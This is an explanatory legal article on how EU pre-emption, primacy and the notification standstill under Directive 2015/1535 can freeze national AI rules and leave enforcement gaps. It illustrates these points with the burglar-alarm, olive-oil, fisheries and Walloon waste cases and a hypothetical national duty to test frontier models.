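# National AI rules held back by EU law, and the gaps this leaves

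## How EU law can hold back a national rule

The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 countries, its member states, which have given part of their lawmaking power to common institutions. Once those institutions have passed a law on a subject, national parliaments often may not pass their own. This is true of toy safety, fishing, personal data and, since the EU adopted its AI Act, much of artificial intelligence. An EU law can block national laws on a subject years before it starts to bind companies. In the meantime, there may be no enforceable rule against the risk that worried a national parliament.

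Four EU institutions recur in the cases. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and supervises how member states apply them. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, adopt the laws jointly. The Court of Justice interprets them, often in answer to a question from a national court. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, stress that the EU is not a sovereign state and has no inherent powers. It can legislate only where the member states have given it the power by treaty. The two main treaties are the Treaty on European Union and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).

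### Who may legislate

EU lawyers call a power to make law a "competence". The opening part of the TFEU, *Part One Principles*, sorts the EU's competences by how much power they leave to the member states. In a few areas the EU's competence is exclusive: the customs union, competition rules for the internal market, monetary policy for the euro countries, trade policy, and the conservation of fish and other marine life. A member state may legislate in these areas only with the EU's permission or to carry out an EU act, even if the EU has passed no law there. The EU's competence is weakest in health, industry, culture, tourism and education, where it may support national policies but may not harmonise national law.

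Most cases fall between these two ends, in areas of shared competence such as the internal market, consumer protection and the environment. Both the EU and member states may legislate in these areas, but under Article 2(2) TFEU, member states exercise their competence only "to the extent that the Union has not exercised its ...". The resulting loss of national power is called pre-emption. Member states regain their competence to the extent that the EU decides to stop exercising its own.

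When the EU legislates under a power it shares with member states, they lose only the power to regulate what the EU law governs. Under *Protocol (No 25) on the Exercise of Shared Competence*, annexed to the treaties, the EU's use of its power "only covers those elements governed by the Union act in question". If an EU law regulated only the brakes of bicycles, for example, national parliaments could still regulate the lights. The boundary is rarely so clear in real laws, and many disputes over pre-emption are about which "elements" an EU act governs.

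EU regulations normally have two start dates, which can be years apart. A regulation becomes law when it enters into force, but its duties bind people only from its date of application. Article 2(2) of the treaty does not specify on which of these dates the EU has "exercised" its competence. It is clearer that member states regain their power only when the EU decides to stop exercising its own. On the plain wording, a delay is not such a decision, so a late EU rule does not by itself return power to national parliaments.

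### Regulations and directives

EU legislation comes mainly as regulations and directives, which leave member states different amounts of work. Article 288 TFEU defines both (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2012). A regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so companies and citizens must obey it as it stands. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the form and methods, so each parliament writes its own law to reach that result. According to guidance from the Dutch central bank, DNB, a member state may not convert a regulation into national law, and the regulation overrides any national law that conflicts with it, whereas a directive always has a deadline for conversion.

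The EU tends to choose a regulation when it wants more uniformity. Its data protection law began as a directive in 1995. As Kaminski and Selbst recount, the national versions differed so widely that the EU replaced the directive in 2016 with a regulation, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act has been a regulation from the start.

### The market clause

Every EU law needs a legal basis, a treaty article that empowers the EU to adopt it. For rules on products and online services, this is usually Article 114 TFEU, which allows the Parliament and the Council to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market, the area in which goods, people, services and capital move freely between member states (*Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2020). A common rule makes trade easier because a manufacturer would otherwise have to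 adapt its product, or at least its paperwork, to 27 sets of safety rules.

Article 114 does not cover taxation, the free movement of persons or the rights of employees. When the Commission proposes laws under it on health, safety, the environment or consumer protection, it must start from a high level of protection. Member states can also depart from harmonised rules in two narrow cases. The Commission may approve a stricter national rule as a derogation after harmonisation, and some EU laws contain a safeguard clause that permits temporary national action against a risk.

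A national initiative can prompt the EU law that displaces it. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, writes that the EU adopted the AI Act partly to deal with harms that existing law did not sufficiently cover and partly because it feared that member states would split the market by adopting their own AI rules. The Act's preamble supports the second explanation. It mentions that some member states had already explored national rules, and it gives the risk of divergence as a reason for using Article 114.

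Critics think the EU has stretched Article 114 TFEU a long way. Kaminski and Selbst compare its growth to that of the US federal government's power over interstate commerce, since so many subjects affect a market. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) describes the change more favourably, as a move from opening a common market to building a regulated one that also protects fundamental rights. Hungary raised the objection at the Court of Justice in 2024, when it challenged the EU's regulation on media freedom. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, it argued that the regulation does not govern the economic side of the media and so cannot rest on Article 114. Such challenges also matter to national lawmakers, because an EU law that the Court annuls no longer pre-empts national rules.

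### When the two levels collide

If a member state legislates anyway, the principle of primacy requires its courts to apply EU law over the conflicting national law. The principle comes from a dispute over an electricity bill. In 1962 Italy nationalised its electricity industry. Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of the companies concerned, refused to pay his bills and argued before a Milan court that the nationalisation broke the treaty founding the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, as Le 15e jour's *Costa ruling* relates. In 1964 the Court of Justice held in his case that Community law is part of each member state's legal system and prevails over national law.

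No treaty article states the primacy of EU law, even now. The governments that negotiated the current treaties instead attached a statement, EUR-Lex's *Declaration concerning primacy* (2016), in which they recall and accept the Court's settled case law. Primacy covers national acts of every kind, whether from a parliament or a ministry, according to EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law*.

Primacy means that EU law prevails over a conflicting national law, whereas pre-emption removes a member state's power to make the national law at all. Pre-emption can therefore apply even to a national rule that adds to an EU act without contradicting it.

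Member states also have a looser obligation, the duty of sincere cooperation. Article 4(3) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* requires them to help carry out the EU's tasks and to "refrain from any measure which could jeopardise the attainment of the Union's objectives". Because the wording does not depend on any particular EU law having begun to apply, it offers a possible argument against a national rule while EU legislation is still being prepared. The argument is vague, since almost any national rule might complicate EU negotiations. The same article also limits the EU's role by leaving national security as the sole responsibility of each member state.

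### Floors and ceilings

Even where the EU has legislated, member states may have room for their own rules, depending on the kind of harmonisation. Minimum harmonisation sets a standard that national rules must meet but can exceed. For example, the 2003 working-time directive guarantees workers four weeks of paid leave a year. Austria can give its workers five because the directive permits national rules that are better for workers.

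Maximum harmonisation is a floor and a ceiling at once, so national law may neither weaken the EU rule nor exceed it. Someone who buys shoes online from a shop in the EU has 14 days to change their mind, under a 2011 directive on consumer rights. A national parliament may not cut the period to ten days, and it may not extend it to thirty either, however popular that would be with shoppers. (A shop remains free to offer thirty.)

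Both examples are directives, so the form of an EU law does not show which kind of harmonisation it contains. A single law can also contain both kinds. Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, according to the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That article sets only a minimum standard, while other provisions of the Act leave national parliaments much less room, though how much less is disputed.

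### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act is an EU regulation that treats AI largely as a product and sets duties according to risk. It prohibits some practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools and AI in medical devices, and it requires openness about chatbots and artificially generated images. Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that sells software for ranking job applications is a provider, and the employer who ranks applicants with it is a deployer. The Act also covers companies outside the EU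 if they sell into the EU or if people there use their system's output.

The Act distinguishes AI systems from the general-purpose AI models they are built on. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. It becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, according to a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models that power it are models. According to the European Commission, an AI agent, which carries out tasks with some independence, typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it has some form of interface. The most capable models are classed as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and their providers must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.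 National authorities supervise most systems, while the AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the models. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, also gives the AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of systems built on a model from the same company or group.

### Three forms of freeze

A national rule is frozen when a member state does not adopt or apply it because EU law on the matter exists or is on its way. This can happen in three ways, which differ in how much choice the government has.

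Under a notification standstill, a member state that drafts a technical regulation, meaning a compulsory requirement for a product or an online service, must send the draft to the Commission and wait, normally for three months, before adopting it. The wait gives the Commission and the other member states time to object, and it applies even if the draft is lawful.

Pre-emption goes deeper because the member state no longer has the power to make the rule. Redrafting the rule or waiting longer will not help, and it stays blocked until the EU changes its own law or an exception applies. The preamble to the AI Act describes the Act as preventing member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. A preamble is not binding, but the Court of Justice interprets the binding articles in light of it, as Kaminski and Selbst point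 out.

Voluntary waiting occurs when a government expects EU legislation and shelves a rule that it could lawfully adopt. It may want to avoid having parliament work for a year on a law that the EU then displaces, or making companies adapt twice. This is the hardest form to prove, because a government that has lost interest in a rule can blame the EU.

### Three kinds of enforcement gap

Freezing a national rule does harm only if something goes uncovered during the freeze. If an EU rule already applies and an authority enforces it, losing the national rule may matter little. An enforcement gap arises when one of three things is missing.

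Smuha notes that AI systems outside the AI Act's categories face no new requirements under it. The Act also does not cover research and testing before a system or model reaches the market. Older laws on consumer protection, product safety and personal data still apply, so the gap this leaves may be smaller than it looks.

In other cases, the EU duty exists but lawmakers have postponed the date from which it binds anyone. This happened with duties for high-risk AI. The technical standards meant to show providers how to comply came late, and the 2026 regulation amending the AI Act lists that delay among its reasons for the changes.

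Finally, a duty may apply but have no enforcer, because a member state has not yet set up the authority or because the power belongs to a body that cannot yet use it. The same regulation records delays in setting up national governance for the AI Act. The split between systems and models can have a similar effect, because a national authority that sees a danger in a model may have no power to act on it and have to rely on the AI Office.

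A freeze may leave no gap if older law already covers the problem, and a gap can open without a freeze where member states were free to act but did nothing. Each of the cases that follow, from burglar alarms to the most capable AI models, therefore raises two separate questions: which form of freeze held the national rule back, and which kind of gap, if any, the freeze left.

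## The notification standstill: alarm systems, olive oil and the 2015 directive

The duty to send draft rules to the Commission began with a 1983 directive that covered only products. The EU extended it to online services in August 1999, and it is now set out in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015). The procedure aims to find trade barriers while a text is still easy to change, because suing a government over a law already in force is far more cumbersome. Italy's artificial intelligence bill and France's rules for online platforms both went through this procedure.

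### What a member state must notify

The directive applies to "technical regulations", a broad term that covers product specifications, such as requirements on size, safety, labelling or testing. The term also includes rules on what happens to a product after sale, such as a return scheme for packaging, as well as rules on online services and bans on a product or service. The government's motive does not affect whether a measure is a technical regulation. The Court of Justice held in Bic Benelux (1997), one of the judgments collected in the European Commission's *Case-law on Directive (EU) 2015/1535*, that a measure to protect the environment can be one.

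The directive covers only rules that are compulsory, whether in law or in practice. If a government signs a voluntary agreement that commits an industry's companies to technical requirements in the general interest, it must notify the agreement. It must also notify a tax break that steers buyers towards products meeting such requirements.

Each member state notifies a draft rule through a central contact point while it can still make substantial changes, and explains why it needs the rule. The Commission passes the draft to the other governments and normally publishes it, with translations, in the TRIS database, where companies and citizens can comment. They commented 611 times in the year to September 2025, according to the Commission's *Notifications in the field of technical regulations (TRIS) and services (IMI)*.

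The Commission and the other member states can send comments, which do not delay the notifying state but which it must take into account "as far as possible". They can also send a detailed opinion arguing that the draft would obstruct trade between member states. This lengthens the standstill, and the notifying state must report what it will do in response. Once the standstill ends, the state can still adopt its text over the objection, and the Commission's remedy is to start infringement proceedings, which may end before the Court of Justice.

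### From three months to eighteen

Every period in Article 6 of the directive runs from the day the Commission receives the draft, so a longer period replaces a shorter one rather than adding to it.

A detailed opinion delivered within the basic three-month standstill extends it to six months for a product rule and to four months for a rule on online services or a voluntary agreement.

Only the Commission can impose a longer block, and it must do so within the first three months. It can block a draft for twelve months by announcing that it intends to propose or adopt EU legislation on the matter, or by finding that a proposal already before the Parliament and the Council covers the matter. The block extends to eighteen months if, during those twelve months, the Council adopts its position at first reading, which is its formal response to the Parliament's first vote on a proposal. These longer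 blocks end early if the Commission gives up its plan or withdraws its proposal, or if the EU adopts the legislation.

An intention to legislate has to be explicit. The European Commission's *Single Market Transparency Directive*, a guide to the procedure, gives the example of an entry in the Commission's annual legislative programme.

### Whether an AI rule concerns a product or a service

If the Commission announces that it will propose a law on AI, Article 6(3) lets it delay a national product rule for a year, but not a national rule on online services. Once it has presented the proposal, Article 6(4) lets it delay both.

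The Commission interprets its power to block drafts on services more narrowly than the directive's wording requires. According to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2022), the Commission can block such a draft only if it also conflicts with the EU proposal. Article 6(4) of the directive contains no such condition. A government could cite the document against a block, but only the directive is binding.

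The directive defines an online service as one normally provided for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the user's individual request. A chatbot on a website or app fits this definition well. The payment need not come from the user, since the Court counts advertising revenue as payment. A model built into a robot or a hearing aid looks more like part of a product. Model weights that anyone can download for free are harder to classify, because it is unclear who pays for what.

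A rule on services needs notifying only if it is "specifically aimed" at online services. In VG Media (2019), the Court held that a German rule stopping search engines from showing newspaper extracts was aimed at them, so Germany should have notified it. In Star Taxi App (2020), it held that a rule covering all taxi dispatching, whether by telephone or by app, did not need notifying. A law on testing AI models "however supplied" might escape on the same reasoning, but the alarm and olive oil cases show why relying on this would be risky.

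Italy, at least, has treated one AI measure as a rule on services. On 31 March 2026 it notified the *Guidelines for the adoption of Artificial Intelligence in public administration* (2026), written by AgID, the government's digital agency. It filed them under "information society services", the EU's term for online services. Italy chose that category itself, and its choice does not settle how a court would classify a duty on model developers.

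### Urgency and exclusions

Article 6(7) lifts the standstill in an emergency. The state must still notify, but it may adopt the rule at once if serious and unforeseeable circumstances affecting public health or safety, or animals or plants, leave no time for consultation. For online services, the grounds also include public policy, in particular the protection of minors. The test is looser for online financial services, where the circumstances need not be unforeseeable.

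The Commission judges each request and interprets the exception strictly. Its guide mentions two kinds of online measure that it accepted, one against websites that incite terrorism and one on cooperation between encrypted messaging providers and intelligence bodies during the expansion of the so-called Islamic State. It refuses requests based on economic grounds, a deadline for converting a directive into national law, or the political calendar before an election. After a refusal, the standstill runs from the original notification, so a failed request does not lengthen the state's wait.

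Under Article 7, a state need not notify a rule that only carries out a binding EU act or a judgment of the Court, or one that only amends a rule as the Commission has asked. It also need not notify a measure under a safeguard clause in an EU law, which has its own control procedure. The state must notify tax and financial incentives but need not wait before adopting them. Article 1 excludes measures to protect workers when they use a product, as long as the measures do not change the product.

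### The burglar alarms

In 1990 Belgium passed a law on security firms. Anyone running such a firm needed a licence from the Home Affairs Ministry, and alarm systems could go on sale only after official approval. A royal decree of May 1991 set out the approval tests, which included checks for false alarms and resistance to tampering. Belgium did not notify the European Commission of the decree.

In January 1994 CIA Security sued two competitors, Signalson and Securitel, for unfair trading before the commercial court in Liège. The competitors had been claiming that CIA Security's Andromède alarm did not meet Belgian requirements. They counterclaimed, asking the court to stop CIA Security from doing business because it had no licence and its alarm had no approval. The Liège court asked the Court of Justice whether it had to apply the Belgian rules.

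In *CIA Security International SA v Signalson SA and Securitel SPRL* (1996), the European Court of Justice held that the licence for firms was not a technical regulation, because it described companies rather than their products. The testing decree was a technical regulation, and because Belgium had not notified it, national courts had to refuse to apply it. A company could rely on this even in a dispute with another company.

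The 1983 directive did not mention any such penalty. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom argued that it concerned only dealings between governments and the Commission, and that states kept their power to make the rules. The Court relied on the directive's purpose, which was to protect trade by checking drafts in advance. That works only if governments submit their drafts, and they have more reason to do so if courts will not enforce unnotified rules. The Court distinguished Enichem Base (1989), which concerned a duty to tell the Commission of draft waste rules. That duty came with no standstill and no procedure for controlling the drafts, so breaking it did not make a local rule unlawful. The penalty therefore does not apply to every EU duty to notify.

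The most important objection for safety law came from the British government, which argued that courts leave a legal vacuum if they ignore unnotified rules. This could be serious where the rules protect people. The Court replied that a state that needs to act quickly can use the urgency procedure. That procedure covers emergencies, but it does little for a government that discovers years later that it failed to notify a rule. Belgium notified a nearly identical decree only in February 1993, after formal proceedings by the Commission, and adopted it on 31 March 1994. Until then, for almost three years, no court could enforce its alarm tests against a seller. Security firms still needed a licence, so the trade was not wholly unregulated.

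### The olive oil

Italy did notify its olive oil bill, though only after the Commission asked it to. The bill, which reached parliament in January 1998, allowed oil to carry the words "produced in Italy" only if the whole process, from harvest to packaging, had taken place there. It required oil made in Italy that contained foreign oil to show the percentages and countries of origin. The Commission received the draft on 4 May and gave 5 August as the end of the standstill. On 23 July it announced that it would legislate on the subject itself and asked Italy to wait twelve months.

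Italy's president signed the law on 3 August. The next day the Commission warned that the law would be unenforceable if Italy published it before 4 May 1999. Spain and Portugal, both olive oil producers, sent detailed opinions asking for changes. Italy published the law anyway on 29 August, and it entered into force the day after.

A month later Unilever delivered 648 litres of extra virgin olive oil to a company called Central Food, for about 5.3 million lire (€2,750). Central Food refused to pay because the labels did not comply with the new law. Unilever sued in Milan, arguing that the court should not apply that law. *Community Directives* (2001), a case note in the Cambridge Law Journal, explains that Unilever needed the Court to extend the alarm ruling from governments that fail to notify to governments that notify but then do not wait.

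In *Unilever Italia* (2000), the European Court of Justice extended this principle to rules that a state notifies but then adopts during the standstill. The Court reasoned that such rules can create the same obstacles to trade as rules never notified, and that the waiting period exists so that others can examine the draft. The Milan court therefore had to disregard Italy's olive oil labelling law, even in a dispute over a private contract. Italy had also argued that it was only carrying out an older EU directive on food labels, which required a statement of origin where leaving it out would mislead buyers. The Court rejected this because the directive was so general that it left Italy to design the rules itself.

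The main criticism of the ruling is that it makes a private company bear the consequences of a government's mistake. The Court had long held that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on individuals, and Italy and Denmark relied on this principle. Central Food had obeyed an Italian law that was in force, but it lost its reason for refusing the oil because Italy had broken a directive.

The Court answered that the principle did not apply, because the notification directive "creates neither rights nor obligations for individuals". The directive only stops the national court from applying the Italian labelling law, and ordinary contract law then decides who pays. The distinction is formally sound, but it does not help the buyer. Central Food could not easily have known about the problem either. The Commission's published notice had given 5 August as the end of the standstill, and Italy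 published the law more than three weeks after that date. The buyer would have had to notice that the president had signed the law two days too early, or know of the Commission's announcement to the Italian authorities in July.

The penalty applies only where the national rule hinders the use or sale of a product that does not comply with it. In Município de Palmela (2017), the Court also held that the penalty affects only the technical regulation, not the rest of the law containing it.

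There was only a small gap in the rules while Italy was supposed to wait. The older EU directive already dealt with misleading labels, and on 22 December 1998, less than eight months after the notification, the Commission adopted a regulation on the origin labelling of virgin and extra virgin olive oil, which ended the block early. The Commission could move this fast because it could adopt the regulation itself, whereas a new EU law on AI models would normally have to pass through the Parliament and the Council.

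### How often the Commission uses the long blocks

The Commission rarely blocks a draft for long. Of the 3,553 drafts that member states notified between 2016 and 2020, it postponed five for twelve months, about one in 700. According to the staff document, three of these postponements followed an announcement that the Commission would legislate, and two were based on an existing proposal. The Commission uses this power cautiously, according to its guide, because nobody can predict how long an EU law will take. Its report for October 2024 to September 2025 describes the long block but does not include the number of times it was used.

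Detailed opinions are much more common. In the same five years the Commission issued 212 and member states 243, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)481* (2022). They often work. In 2019 France wanted packers of blended honey to list the countries of origin by weight and to highlight any that supplied more than a fifth. The Commission objected that this went beyond the EU's honey directive, and France agreed to change the draft. But the Commission was satisfied with 72% of the replies to its opinions in 2016 and only 9% in 2020. Either governments have become less accommodating or the Commission has become harder to please, though some of the later exchanges may still have been open when the Commission counted the replies.

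States asked for urgency 346 times in those years, and the Commission agreed 283 times. More than half of the requests came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Medicines, chemicals and medical equipment made up most of the total, and only 12 requests concerned online services. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how an urgent AI rule would fare.

### A duty to test frontier models, date by date

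Suppose a government drafts a law requiring developers to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before release, and the Commission receives the draft on Monday 1 March 2027.

In practice the Commission adds a day when it calculates the three-month standstill. Italy notified a draft on checking the age of internet users on 16 October 2024, and the European Commission (2024) put the end of the standstill at 17 January 2025. The table below counts the same way and treats the end date as the first day on which the state may adopt its law. A careful ministry would wait one more day.

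| What happens after notification on 1 March 2027 | Earliest adoption of a product rule | Earliest adoption of a rule on online services |
|---|---|---|
| No detailed opinion and no block | 2 June 2027 | 2 June 2027 |
| The Commission or another state delivers a detailed opinion by the end of the three months | 2 September 2027 | 2 July 2027 |
| The Commission announces that it intends to legislate | 2 March 2028 | 2 June 2027, as this block does not apply |
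| The Commission finds that an existing EU proposal covers the matter | 2 March 2028 | 2 March 2028 |
| The Council adopts its first-reading position during a twelve-month block | 2 September 2028 | 2 September 2028, if the block rests on an existing proposal |
| The Commission accepts a request for urgency, say on 8 March 2027 | 8 March 2027 | 8 March 2027 |

A government cannot count on a reaction until the standstill is nearly over. The European Commission sent its detailed opinion on Italy's age-check draft on 15 January 2025, two days before the standstill was due to end. It did not acknowledge receiving the adopted text until October of that year.

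Amending a draft can restart the three-month standstill. The directive requires a second notification whenever a change significantly widens the draft's scope, adds requirements, makes them stricter or brings forward the timetable, but not when a change only softens the draft. If parliament added a duty to report accidents and the government notified the new text on 24 May 2027, a new standstill would run until 25 August.

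Urgency would be difficult to establish, because the circumstances must be unforeseeable as well as serious, and governments have discussed the dangers of frontier models for years. A ministry that had spent months on a general testing law could hardly claim the law was urgent. It would have a better case for a short order after a specific event, such as the discovery that a model already on sale gives working instructions for making a weapon.

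A government that wants to act quickly could also use an instrument other than a law. A voluntary testing agreement with developers would face the three-month standstill, which a detailed opinion would extend to four months, but Article 7(3) exempts it from the long blocks. A tax incentive for tested models would have to be notified but would face no standstill. Either would be weaker than a law, since a developer could decline to sign or forgo the incentive.

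If the government instead adopted its law on 15 May 2027, a developer could release an untested model and ask the national courts to disregard the duty to test. The same argument would work against a customer who refused to pay for the model because it was untested.

Article 6(4) concerns proposals, so the AI Act, which is already adopted, cannot trigger a twelve-month block, though a proposal to amend its rules on testing models could. Without such a proposal, the Commission would more likely send a detailed opinion arguing that the national duty conflicts with the Act. Waiting until September would not resolve such a conflict.

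Even the longest block would be short compared with the time AI legislation takes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. If a member state had notified its own AI law on the day of the proposal, a twelve-month block would have ended in April 2022, more than two years before adoption. If the EU adopts its act before the block ends, the block lapses that day, but the state may still be unable to pass its law because the EU act can pre-empt it.

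## When EU rules are late: the fisheries and waste cases

Unlike a notification standstill, pre-emption has no end date that a ministry can work out in advance, and it can keep a national parliament from legislating even while there is no EU rule to obey. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in a series of fishing disputes in the 1970s and early 1980s, and again in a 1997 case about hazardous waste.

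### Sole, plaice and an unused power

The European Economic Community agreed the outline of a common fisheries policy in 1970. Its basic principle was equal access, so a member state's fishing rules could not put other members' boats at a disadvantage. The policy left catch limits for later. When the United Kingdom, Ireland and Denmark joined in 1973, Article 102 of their accession terms required the Council to set conditions for conserving fish stocks by the sixth year after accession. The Court later fixed this deadline at 31 December 1978.

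Fish stocks still needed protection in the meantime, and an international convention on the North-East Atlantic set the Netherlands a 1975 quota of 9,200 tonnes of sole and 47,000 tonnes of plaice. To stay within it, the Dutch authorities rationed fishing, and on some Saturdays only boats with odd registration numbers could go out for sole. Prosecutors accused a fisherman named Kramer of landing more than 300 kilograms of sole from an even-numbered boat, UK 86. They accused other defendants of fishing near the coast with boats that were too large and powerful. The defendants argued that the Netherlands no longer had the power to make such rules.

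The Commission took the fishermen's side and argued that the Community's 1970 regulations already ruled out national catch limits. The European Court of Justice disagreed in *Judgment of the Court, Cornelis Kramer and Others* (1976). It held that the Dutch rules could stand because the Community had the power to fix quotas but had not yet fully used it. The Court did not regard the rules as a barrier to trade either, because a quota reduces the catch for a time to maintain the supply of fish in the long run.

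The judgment set two limits on this freedom. National power would end when the Council acted or, at the latest, when the six years ran out. Until then, member states could not enter into international commitments that would hinder the Community's later work on conservation.

In November 1976 the governments agreed in The Hague to adopt their own conservation measures only if common ones were not in place in time, and to seek the Commission's approval for any national measure. *Zur Rechtsprechung des EuGH in Fischereifragen* (1981), a German survey of the fisheries judgments, shows that the Court read this duty to consult strictly. One day's notice to the Commission was too short, as was four days' notice of a measure whose scope the British government had not explained. Sending only the text of a rule did not count as consultation.

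### Commission v United Kingdom

The six years ended without a common policy because the ministers in the Council could not agree unanimously. From December 1978 they passed a series of temporary decisions that kept the Hague procedure going.

In March 1979 the British government told the Commission it planned to tighten its conservation rules. The Commission had similar proposals before the Council and asked the British to hold off and send their drafts. Talks in the Council then failed, largely because the British refused to compromise, according to the German survey. The Commission received the drafts on 19 June and objected at once, but the United Kingdom brought the rules into force on 1 July.

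Five of the orders set mesh sizes for nets and the minimum size at which boats could land certain catches, including Norway lobster. The Commission took the United Kingdom to court over these five and two older orders that required licences to catch herring in the Irish Sea and around the Isle of Man. In practice, the licences had shut out Irish, French and Dutch boats.

The Commission argued that the power to conserve fish had passed to the Community for good on 1 January 1979, so a member state needed the Commission's permission if the Council could not act. The British government answered that each state kept a residual power over its own waters while the Council failed to use its power. It said it had consulted the Commission, and nobody disputed that its net and size rules were genuine conservation measures, broadly in line with the Commission's own proposals.

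On 5 May 1981 the Court ruled for the Commission in Case 804/79. It held that the Council's failure to act did not return any power to the member states, and that the national measures in force at the end of 1978 stayed as they were. Member states could still protect fish stocks while the Council failed to agree. They had a duty to do so, but only as "trustees of the common interest" and no longer in their own right. They had to consult the Commission in detail and seek its approval in good faith, and they could not adopt a measure over its objections, reservations or conditions.

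In practice this gave the Commission a veto and kept the trustees' role small. In *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl*, which gave the Court non-binding advice in a later case, Reischl (1981) interpreted the judgment to mean that a state could adjust its existing measures if biology or fishing technology required it, but could not start a new conservation policy.

One objection is that the treaty gave the decision to the Council, and the Court in effect handed part of it to the Commission. In a Dutch case, the French government made the related argument that the Commission's proposals had no legal force and could not justify national quotas. A good practical reply is that accepting the British argument would have let a government block common rules in the Council and then write its own for its own waters. The ruling removed that incentive, and the German survey concludes that governments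 could then avoid needing the Commission's consent only by ending the deadlock.

### A trawler captain and a cod quota

On 16 October 1979 the Royal Navy arrested Robert Tymen, the captain of a French trawler, about 50 miles off the Pembrokeshire coast. He was fishing for Norway lobster, and the mesh of his nets was smaller than the new British minimum. The Crown Court in Cardiff fined him £250, ordered him to pay £100 in costs and confiscated the nets. Tymen appealed, and the Court of Appeal referred the case to the Court of Justice.

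The British net rule largely matched the Commission's proposal but took effect two months before the Commission's proposed start date of 1 September 1979. The British government therefore argued that from September the rule had the Commission's tacit approval. Reischl advised the Court to reject this argument, and added that a member state could not punish anyone under a rule that breached Community law. On that view, nobody could be convicted under the rule for fishing in October, even though the Commission favoured its minimum mesh size. Britain could not easily fall back on its earlier rule either. In October 1979 the Court had condemned the 1977 order that set it, because the government had not notified the other member states or the Commission in advance.

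The Netherlands did better by first obtaining the Commission's express approval for its 1979 limits, which included 10,165 tonnes of North Sea cod and were in line with the Commission's proposals. After judging that Dutch boats had used up the quota, the minister closed the fishery from 3 September. In October a boat belonging to the firm Van Dam still landed cod. The firm argued that neither the Community nor the Netherlands had valid rules, which left a gap in the law. Reischl (1981), in another *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl*, answered that the duty to cooperate with the Community obliged member states to protect the stocks, and that the Commission could give its consent when the Council failed to act. The Court agreed in June 1981, so the Dutch limits stood.

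The deadlock outlasted these cases. On 27 July 1981 fisheries ministers tried to agree on reopening herring fishing west of Scotland, with 67% of the Community's catch there going to the United Kingdom. A British minister told Parliament the next day that they had failed to reach even an interim deal (Hansard, 1981). The European Commission's *Declaration of the Commission of 27 July 1981* (1981) relied on the judgment against the United Kingdom to address the member states directly, as a precaution until the Council decided. The regulation that finally set up a Community conservation system is dated 25 January 1983 (European Court of Justice, 1991).

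Pre-emption had therefore lasted just over four years without common rules to replace national ones. The gap was limited because old national measures remained in place and new ones were possible where the Commission agreed. Fish stocks were exposed mainly where a new danger called for a measure that the Commission opposed, or where a government adopted a measure without the Commission's consent and the courts would not enforce it.

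These judgments concern a power that belongs to the Community alone, so they do not apply straightforwardly to product safety or AI, where the EU shares power with the member states. If the EU has not legislated in an area of shared power, *Kramer* is the closer precedent, and the member states may legislate.

### The Walloon waste order

Before the deadline for converting a directive into national law, a member state may want to pass its own rules on the same subject.

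On 9 April 1992 the government of Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, issued an order on toxic or hazardous waste. Inter-Environnement Wallonie, an environmental association, asked Belgium's highest administrative court to annul it (Van Calster, 2000, *Judgment of the Court of 18 December 1997 in Case C-129/96*). The association argued, among other things, that the order conflicted with the Community's directive on waste, although Belgium still had time to convert the directive's 1991 amendments into national law. The parties also disagreed about what counted as waste. The European Court of Justice sided with the association on this point, holding that a substance can be waste even if it forms an integral part of an industrial production process (European Court of Justice, 1997, press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-129/96*).

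In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie/Région Wallonne* (1997), the Belgian court asked the European Court of Justice whether a government may adopt a rule that contradicts a directive before the deadline for implementing it. The Court held that a member state does not have to adopt the directive's measures early, but until the deadline it must refrain from measures "liable seriously to compromise" the result the directive requires. The Court based this on the duty of loyal cooperation, the treaty's definition of a directive and the directive itself. It left the Belgian court to apply the test, taking into account whether Wallonia meant the order to implement the directive fully and definitively, and what effect the conflicting provisions would have over time.

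Suppose a directive requires every factory storing a certain solvent to have a permit by 2030. In 2028, a member state may leave its factories without permits or already require them. It may also pass a law covering only the largest factories as a first stage. But it would risk breaching EU law if it exempted existing factories for twenty years, because many of them would still lack permits long after 2030.

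The waste judgment thus leaves governments far more freedom than the fisheries judgment does. Under it, a state does not need the Commission's consent, and a rule that merely falls short of the directive for a while is lawful. It does not stop a state from protecting people before the deadline, although a draft that counts as a technical regulation must still go through the notification standstill. If a danger goes unregulated until then, it is usually because the national government chose to wait.

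### A regulation in force but not yet applied

A regulation raises a harder problem, because the period between its entry into force and its application is mainly meant to give companies and authorities time to prepare. Neither the fisheries judgments nor the waste judgment settles whether a national parliament may set its own rules for that period.

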